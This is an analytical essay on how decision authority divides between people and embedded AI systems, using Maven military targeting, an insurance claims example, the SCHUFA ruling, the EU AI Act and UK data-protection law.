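# Where human decision authority ends when AI models are embedded in larger software systems

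## AI models as parts of larger systems

An embedded model is an AI model that runs as one component of a larger software system and produces output for other components or people to use. Armed forces use embedded models to find possible targets in sensor data, insurers use them to score claims, and companies use them to carry out sequences of office tasks. In many of these settings a person remains formally in charge, but the software selects what that person sees, proposes actions and sometimes takes them, so it can be hard to tell afterwards who or what made the decision.

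Someone who consults a chatbot types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An embedded model's output usually goes through more steps before it leads to any action, and it may be a number that no person ever reads. Software called the orchestration layer sets the order of these steps and passes data between models, rules, databases and people. It might compare the model's output with a fixed rule, send the case to a second model, and display the result on a screen. Each step can drop, reorder or reword what it receives. The difference is a matter of degree, since commercial chatbots also run filters and search tools that users don't see.

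*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a military case, the MetaConstellation data platform from the US company Palantir. The platform takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking systems and social media. Vision models detect and track objects in the images, while language-processing systems search the text for locations and signs of hostile intent. Palantir says users can write rules that trigger notifications under certain conditions and can query the platform in plain English, though Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. An officer receives such a notification without having asked a model anything. Someone wrote the rule, several models supplied the inputs, and anything that didn't meet the rule's conditions produced no notification.

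A decision point is a step where a person or a piece of software settles an outcome that could still go either way. Decision authority is the recognised right to settle a matter, together with the duty to answer for it. Software can settle an outcome, in the sense that its computation determines what happens, but it cannot answer for the result. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, takes this view and holds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. So software may settle a case at one point while the person who has to answer for it is somewhere else, or is hard to find.

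### Support systems, weapons and agents

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced much of the hand-written logic with patterns drawn from data. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) describes a current example, the Maven Smart System, which connects US military operators with sensor feeds and algorithms. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three functions: describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, where enemy troops will move) and recommending (a course of action or a target). One system may perform any or all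 of these.

Under US Defense Department doctrine, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition does not require AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third. Decision-support systems can contribute to all four, though their use in setting goals is so far largely aspirational. The people who deploy an autonomous weapon make a general choice, such as a type of target, and the weapon applies it to particular objects. The user of a decision-support system makes the particular choice. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will therefore attack unless something stops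 it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

An agent is a model that is given tools and a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of actions. An agent told to settle an insurance claim might query a database, write to a hospital for records and issue a payment. It takes over some of the orchestration layer's work because it chooses the steps as it goes rather than following a fixed sequence. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes decision authority as shifting toward agents once they can act. It seems more exact to say that agents settle more of the decision points, since people still have the duty to answer for the result.

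These categories depend on how a system is used at least as much as on how it is built. Blanchard and Bruun explain that in the manual mode of the US Patriot missile system, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages it independently. The use of a support system can also change without a change of mode. Blanchard and Bruun argue that operators who passively approve whatever such a system recommends are using it as a de facto autonomous weapon. In a talk summarised in the Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human machine interaction*, the researcher Klaudia Klonowska instead defines a decision-making system as one with the capacity to connect to the physical means of enforcing its decisions, whatever part a person plays. Her definition identifies what could happen without a person, but determining who made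 a particular decision also requires knowing which mode the system was in and what its operator did.

### Why the rules concentrate on weapons

International rule-making on military AI has mostly addressed autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* explains that AI decision-support systems are not a formal topic there because, in theory, a person makes the targeting decision and the software only helps. In April 2025, a group of legal scholars warned that these systems remain largely unregulated, according to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025).

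In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for limits on the duration, area and number of engagements, and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. These provisions apply only to lethal autonomous weapons. That scope is awkward for the measures against automation bias, which is mainly a hazard for people who read a system's recommendations.

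*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explained that the working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished two ways of choosing targets. In the first, personnel determine a specific group, such as a particular formation. In the second, they name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage, in which case the system still counts as autonomous. On a plain reading, the capability test might cover a Patriot battery even while its crew runs it in manual mode. That may suit a rule about which weapons states can use, but it does not help establish who decided on a given launch.

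Binding rules are still some way off even for weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

Civilian law has a comparable gap. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the EU's data-protection safeguards on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", and they expect most AI deployments to fall outside that description. An organisation might therefore escape the safeguards by placing a person at the last step. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, and the UK regulator insists that human input be meaningful. But Wilson and colleagues judge that it is not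 yet clear what the EU requirement legally entails, and that suppliers rarely explain how they would meet such a standard.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites definitions that Human Rights Watch wrote for weapons in 2012. With a human in the loop, the machine selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The language comes from control engineering. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems by whether they had a person in the loop.

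Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate the first two labels in terms of cause. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, as when software acts only once an operator approves. Baum and Laux call this a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output by default and the person can prevent or change it, as when software gives the operator a limited time to veto. This makes the person a switch. If the operator is absent, the software that needs approval does nothing, while the software that allows a veto goes ahead. An influential scale of automation levels nevertheless puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second were only slightly more automated.

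The definitions work well for a single process, but how they apply to a whole system depends on which process or decision is being considered. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping speed and distance, which the driver only monitors. Baum and Laux imagine a vehicle that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The person can't influence the braking as it happens, but Baum and Laux count adjusting its sensitivity beforehand as an anticipatory way of being on the loop.

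DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no standard for what the person does. Under these labels, a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who understands the inputs and shapes the result. An operator of the US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, must authorise each engagement within a very short time, and some critics consider that operator effectively out of the loop.

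The labels also direct attention to the last operator and away from the people who designed and configured the system. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy's first investigation blamed the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

The term "human in the loop" is not used consistently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* reserves it for systems in which the AI drives the process and people step in selectively, and uses "AI in the loop" where a person remains the main decision-maker. A supplier and a customer could agree on a "human in the loop" while one means the first arrangement and the other means the second.

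DiNapoli would drop the loop vocabulary and judge whole human-machine systems by meaningful human control, the disputed standard that control must be real and not only formal. Wilson and colleagues go further in one respect and argue that most decision systems contain no loop. In a control loop, sensors send information one way and instructions return to the machinery, whereas the outcome of a decision on a loan or a medical referral does not routinely return to the sources of the data. Baum and Laux keep the terms and tie each to a named process. Their approach seems adequate for finding out who decided what, provided it is applied to single decision points. They acknowledge that it does not establish how well the person making the decision is judging.

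### A claims system, step by step

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. A model scores each claim, with higher scores meaning stronger grounds for refusal, and a rule flags every claim that scores above a threshold. For each flagged claim, a second model summarizes the file, and a reviewer then approves or overturns the proposed refusal. Software sends the refusal or makes the payment. It pays unflagged claims without human review.

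| Step | What is still open | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threshold, before any claim arrives | How strong the grounds must be before a claim faces refusal | A manager |
| Scoring the claim and applying the threshold | Whether the software pays at once or proposes a refusal | The first model and the rule together |
| Writing the summary | Which facts from the file the reviewer sees first | The second model |
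| Reviewing a flagged claim | Whether the insurer refuses it | The reviewer |
| Paying or refusing | Nothing, if the software works as intended | Nobody: the software carries out what is already settled |

The same score leads to payment under one threshold and to a proposed refusal under another. If the threshold flags 5% of claims, 500 a month reach a reviewer and 9,500 do not. If the manager lowers the threshold so that it flags 10%, another 500 people a month face refusal unless a reviewer steps in, and the manager has made that decision without reading their files.

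If a claim is not flagged, the software pays it after comparing its score with the threshold, and no person reviews the decision. A reviewer can turn a proposed refusal into a payment but cannot stop the payment of a claim that the model scored too low. If 5% of claims are flagged, the insurer could truthfully say both that a person decides every refusal and that software alone settles 95% of claims.

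In this version, the reviewer is a gate for refusals, because none goes out without the reviewer's approval. Suppose the insurer changes one setting in the orchestration layer so that a refusal goes out after 48 hours unless the reviewer objects. The reviewer is now a switch, able to stop a refusal but not needed to send one, though the screen, the summaries and the reviewer's job title can all stay the same. In a busy week, refusals will go out that nobody has read.

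The summary is harder to classify because it does not settle the claim but determines much of the information the reviewer relies on. If it leaves out a doctor's letter that supports the claimant, a reviewer who would have overturned the refusal may approve it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an operator can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgement by redistributing attention and confidence. The table puts a reviewer with the whole file and half an hour in the same row as one with a summary and twenty seconds. The manager may never have thought of the threshold as a decision about anybody's claim. This leaves open at which of these points a person holds decision authority in fact as well as in name.

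## How the Maven Smart System divides work between software and people

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main platform for finding targets and organising strikes on them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. People often call both the project and the system "Maven", but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, separates them. The project also produces computer-vision models, and the Smart System is where users see their output, combine it with other information and act on it.

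The Pentagon keeps much of the detail secret, so public knowledge comes from demonstrations, officials' remarks, and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) draws on a development exercise that the research team attended in June 2023 and on interviews with people who built and used the platform, but it leaves out technical details because the military was still using the system. Lawfare's reviewer praised Manson's even-handedness but thought readers might wonder whether officials had sometimes given the author a curated view. These sources mostly describe what the software can do, and a particular command may have configured it differently.

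### From sensor data to a target

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version of the platform in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data includes drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and the software puts it all on one map. Analysts used to do this themselves, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

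Users can switch types of data on and off, according to a Pentagon official's demonstration quoted in Bivens's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. Probasco writes that the platform can also restrict data and change the interface by role or clearance, so two people looking at the same place may see different maps. It is unclear what the software does when two sources contradict each other, or whether the map shows how old each item is. An item's age can matter a great deal. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) relays a report that outdated intelligence led US forces to target a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

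Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles, and the screen shows a yellow box around each potential target. A model can box the wrong thing or miss something that matters. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the models, and that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like that of western Iraq. It does not separate the two kinds of error. Soldiers told Probasco's team they had noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and had worked with the developers to improve it.

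Analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, according to CSIS, which says the platform makes this "quick and straightforward". Validation probably catches false boxes more reliably than missing ones, because an analyst who goes from box to box has no prompt to look at the rest of the picture. Analysts also couldn't review all the imagery themselves. The technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the company's satellites. The public accounts don't specify what an analyst has to check before accepting a label, or whether a second person must agree.

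In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a user moves a detection they want to pursue into a targeting workflow. "Left click, right click, left click," he said, in a Business Insider report that Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026) reposted. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay that reconstructs the interface from product demonstrations and instruction material, instead interprets the clicks as turning a point on the map into a formal detection. On either reading, a person nominates something, which then appears on a screen resembling a project-management board, where targets move from left to right through columns for the stages of the process.

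Before anyone fires, staff have to filter the candidates down to lawful targets and rank those by priority. Soldiers practise both steps in Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series through which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the platform. It is uncertain how much of the filtering and ranking the software now does, and at what stage a military lawyer sees the case.

### From a target to an order

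Once a target is in the workflow, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, guns or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel before selecting one. In Stanley's demonstration, the software ranked a .50-calibre machine gun on an armoured vehicle highest.

CSIS says the platform also displays information about civilian populations, but it is unclear whether the ranking takes expected civilian harm into account. A ranking by speed alone might put a large bomb on a nearby aircraft above a smaller one twenty minutes away, and an officer who picks the first option would be accepting that trade-off, perhaps without realizing it.

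The accounts differ on how a strike is ordered. CSIS describes a user who selects an asset and orders the strike in the same interface, whereas Probasco describes software that carries a request up the chain of command for approval. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the system can do either, sending the target to an officer for approval or moving it to execution depending on who is using it. The difference affects who holds decision authority. A user who can order the strike might validate the detection, choose the weapon and give the order alone, while a user without that right only proposes the strike.

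In every version, no strike follows without a human action. Palantir's head of UK and European operations told the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision, and added, "That's the current setup." There may be more people between the order and the weapon. The U.S. Department of War describes an exercise in which an Army rocket unit received its targeting data through Maven, and the unit's crew presumably still had to launch. It is unclear how much an approving officer sees. The officer might see the original image and the analyst's reasons for accepting the label, or only a finished package with a coordinate and a recommended weapon.

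After the strike, users watch its effects on the sensor feeds. Analysts assess the damage, and the platform stores their assessments. It is not clear from the public accounts whether anyone uses the results to correct the vision models, or whether the stored assessments cover civilians.

The military's records do not seem to show reliably whether AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024 US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process",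 then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those Moore had described. If CENTCOM could not know, its first statement is weak evidence that people found the target without AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says they have not so far covered the technology used to choose targets.

### What language models add

The platform's vision models and map do not depend on language models, which came later. Palantir connects the language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS, which saw unpublished Palantir documentation, describes three AIP tools. Maven Threads lets users work on documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build language-model functions without writing code.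 Anthropic's Claude has been the underlying model, though the Pentagon has moved to replace it after a dispute over limits on its use.

Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An anonymous NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. If the two multiply, the total increase is fiftyfold, but CSIS gives neither the baseline nor the method of measurement.

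Accounts conflict over how far these models influence the choice of targets. Reece (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets during planning for the 2026 war with Iran, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Artificial Bureaucracy objects that no language model, including Claude, detects targets or pairs weapons with them. It says the language model summarises documents and answers queries, and that press coverage has credited it with the work of older technology. Forecast International also judged one depiction of Claude's role inaccurate.

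These accounts may be compatible. The Post's sources attributed the suggestions to the combined system, so other components could have located the targets while the language model helped to sort them, which would fit Batir's description. Artificial Bureaucracy seems right about detection but goes too far in concluding that the language model "was never what mattered". A planner who reads a model's summary of 300 candidates may never open the files on those listed near the bottom, even though the model detected none of them.

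### A thousand targets and twenty people

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. Defense One (2026) took the number from fact sheets and other statements by US military units. CSIS says the military used the Maven Smart System to help strike these targets and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before, but does not show the basis for that comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools". Five people familiar with the matter said Maven was among the systems in use. There is no public figure for how many of the targets went through Maven.

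The number also counts targets, not strikes or bombs. Airwars points out that several strikes can hit one target, one strike often releases several munitions, and no standard ratio connects the three. Bivens nevertheless writes that the war opened with "more than 1,000 bombs dropped in a single day".

The other much-repeated figure comes from Probasco's study of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco does not specify the measure of performance. The general who championed the project judged its progress by targeting efficiency, so the comparison may well concern speed or volume. It provides no evidence on how often either cell picked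 the wrong target.

Probasco also mentions that Army leaders in 2024 hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. By March 2026 Airwars, citing the NGA's former director, was describing this as a current ability. The system may have improved, or people repeating the figure may have started to report the goal as an achievement. In both accounts the decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so 1,000 decisions an hour need not mean 1,000 strikes.

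A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time a person can spend on each depends on how many people work in parallel. If 20 people worked round the clock on separate targets, each would handle 50 and could spend about 29 minutes per target. The table applies the same arithmetic to other arrangements. It combines the staff size from an exercise with the target count from a war only for illustration, since neither source gives the number of people who worked on the Iranian targets.

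| Arrangement for 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Average time available per target |
|---|---|
| One officer approves every target, without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 people in two shifts of ten, each person on separate targets | 14 minutes |
| 20 people at work all day, each on separate targets | 29 minutes |
| The same 20 people, with 900 targets already settled before the day began | 4.8 hours for each of the other 100 |

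More than one row could describe the same operation. Twenty analysts might each have 29 minutes per target and then send every target to a single officer, who would have 86 seconds for each. We can't infer anything about deliberation from a strike rate without knowing how many people worked at each decision point.

The last row may be closest to what happened. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the opening campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Many of the targets that CENTCOM listed, such as headquarters and air defence systems, are things a planner could study long in advance, though ships move. The Post's sources also said the hundreds of suggestions came during the planning stage. A target counts the same in the first day's total whether staff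 selected it two years earlier or found it that morning. Early selection also carries a risk, because staff may not have checked the target again shortly before the strike.

More generally, an outsider who counts only the strikes cannot tell how long each target takes to process. By Little's law, the average number of cases in progress in a steady process equals the completion rate multiplied by the average time per case. Two processes can therefore both complete 1,000 targets a day even if one takes three days per target and has 3,000 in progress at once, while the other takes ten minutes and has about seven.

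### Early Maven in Somalia

Most of the figures above concern output. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) examined what happened to civilians after an early version of Maven arrived. The Intercept published the study on 18 November 2026 in collaboration with Airwars, which published its own version as *Maven's dawn*. Manson reports that Maven's vision models reached a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

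| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | roughly 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, but most of the increase reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account arithmetically for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is fairly weak. The shares in the last row correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and at least 31 of 153. If the strikes were independent and the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large perhaps a quarter of the time.

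The Intercept article notes that a system meant to find more targets and speed up targeting would be expected to lead to more strikes, but it also names other possible causes of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare AI-assisted strikes with others from the same months, and the article acknowledges that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

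The underlying records have limits too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) criticised Airwars for including strikes that no source directly attributed to the US, which makes comparisons between periods less reliable. In 2023 Airwars' total rose from 20 to 47, while the number of strikes the US acknowledged rose only from 13 to 15. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, replied that broad criteria catch underreported incidents, which the group then presents to the US military for clarification. The objection probably matters less for 2015 to 2019, because, according to New America, 2023 was the first year in more than a decade in which unacknowledged strikes outnumbered acknowledged ones.

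The military's own count of civilian casualties in Somalia is too small for a useful comparison of the periods before and after Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had accepted only two from more than a decade of operations there, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, after Maven began. Yet the command's internal documents tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

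The study therefore does not show that Maven caused the deaths, but it is evidence against the claim that AI made the campaign safer, at least by enough to appear in the totals. This evidence applies only to an early version of Maven. The 18th Airborne Corps began refining the Maven Smart System in 2020, and language models were added later, so the Somali figures are not enough to judge how the current platform performs.

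Shabibi also describes one attack in which the sequence is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later told the US broadcaster NPR that they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the attack depended on Maven's detection, because nobody had noticed the vehicle, but the commander still decided that it was a threat. It is unclear from Shabibi's account whether the software labelled the vehicle as hostile or merely as a vehicle.

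### Does the speed cost judgement?

CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the shared display and on people's ability to validate the software's labels, but cites no accuracy measurements. Palantir made a similar claim in its reply to the Somalia study, calling its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". According to Bot Mutiny, the article carried no response from the Pentagon.

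The claim has a reasonable argument behind it. Taken literally, Cukor's estimate means that 97 hours of a 100-hour case went to gathering data. If software did all the gathering, the case would take 3 hours, about 33 times faster, and the analyst would have as long to think as before. Probasco adds that the manual process could also introduce errors. But whether analysts keep their 3 hours depends on their commanders, who could use the same software to demand 33 times as many targets or to cut the staff.

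Some of the slow work may also have served as a check. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise who check one another. Artificial Bureaucracy cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre that ran strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers reconsidered risks more methodically when they led a shift, and those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. They also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the slower pace. A fair test of CSIS's claim would compare how often staff approved wrong targets before and after the platform arrived, but neither CSIS nor Probasco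 reports such a comparison.

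## When a recommendation counts as a decision

A decision settles an open matter, while a recommendation proposes how to settle it and leaves the choice to someone else. By these definitions, the Maven Smart System only recommends, since a person must order each strike, and the insurer's model in the claims example only recommends refusals. The definitions work less well when people nearly always follow the output. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) criticizes how often military decision-support systems are presented as tools that merely augment human decisions. Based on reports of how Israel has used such systems since October 2023, the paper argues that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

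Courts and legislators have had to decide when a recommendation counts as a decision about loans, jobs and public benefits. They use three kinds of test, and a single law often combines them. Under a formal test, the decision belongs to whoever signed it or gave the order. A causal test depends on whether the outcome would have differed without the software's output. A qualitative test depends on whether the person had the knowledge, power and time to reach a different answer.

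### A credit score as a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts. This was a formal defence, which treated the lender as the decision-maker because the lender signs the contract.

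The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

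The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be both able and obliged to explain the score. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about its logic, but OQ could not have demanded it from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have it. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the safeguards by having a person take the last step, because the automated decision may already have happened before that person sees the case.

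Such scoring is now unlawful in the EU unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorises it. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

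How far the ruling extends to other software is uncertain. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, called it less than clear that a score can be a decision, and noted that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of what banks do. That description shows that refusals follow low scores, but not that the banks would have lent to the same people without the scores, since a bank might have noticed the missed payments itself. The argument about a gap in protection also depends on there being three parties. An insurer that runs its own model already holds the information a claimant would want, so this argument gives little reason to extend the ruling to the claims example, though the "determining role" argument applies more easily.

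### Material influence in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a causal phrase too, but uses it to classify systems before anyone relies on them. An annex lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, and systems intended for these uses carry duties such as human oversight and logging. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". (A US defence bill also uses the phrase "materially influence".)

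A supplier can claim this exemption if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. The supplier decides whether its system qualifies, under the supervision of national authorities. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

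Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could be exempt from high-risk classification, but it would lose the exemption if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful". Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory. If it produces a specific recommendation on the applicant's case, the Commission considers its role "decisive".

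On this reading, a specific recommendation counts as material influence even if the officer rejects half the recommendations. Article 6(3) is worded in terms of causal influence, but the Commission applies it based on the type of output, not what people do with it. Adding a reviewer makes little difference because, according to the draft, human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose, and a supplier can't win an exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

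The draft also has a rule for embedded models. When several AI systems jointly influence an individual decision, the Commission would classify the whole configuration as one system, and it applies the same principle to agents that act together. A model that summarises files might look preparatory if a supplier sold it alone, but it would no longer count as preparatory once its summaries fed into the same decision as another model's risk score.

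This approach lets a supplier classify a product without tracking how thousands of people use it. It doesn't establish who decided a particular case, because a careful office and a careless one may use the same high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for systems on this list were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

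### Human involvement in the UK and California

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with a qualitative test, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. The UK's data-protection regulator planned new guidance for spring 2026, according to *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for the UK public sector by the London government technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, says the review has to be a real check, done in good time by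 someone competent.

The consequences of this classification depend on the type of data. An organisation may make most significant decisions by software alone, provided it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive categories. An insurer that refuses a medical claim without meaningful human involvement would need the claimant's explicit consent or a narrow legal exception, so the quality of its human review could determine whether the refusal is lawful.

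The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks an "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves every case unread still has that opportunity, so those decisions don't count as entirely automated.

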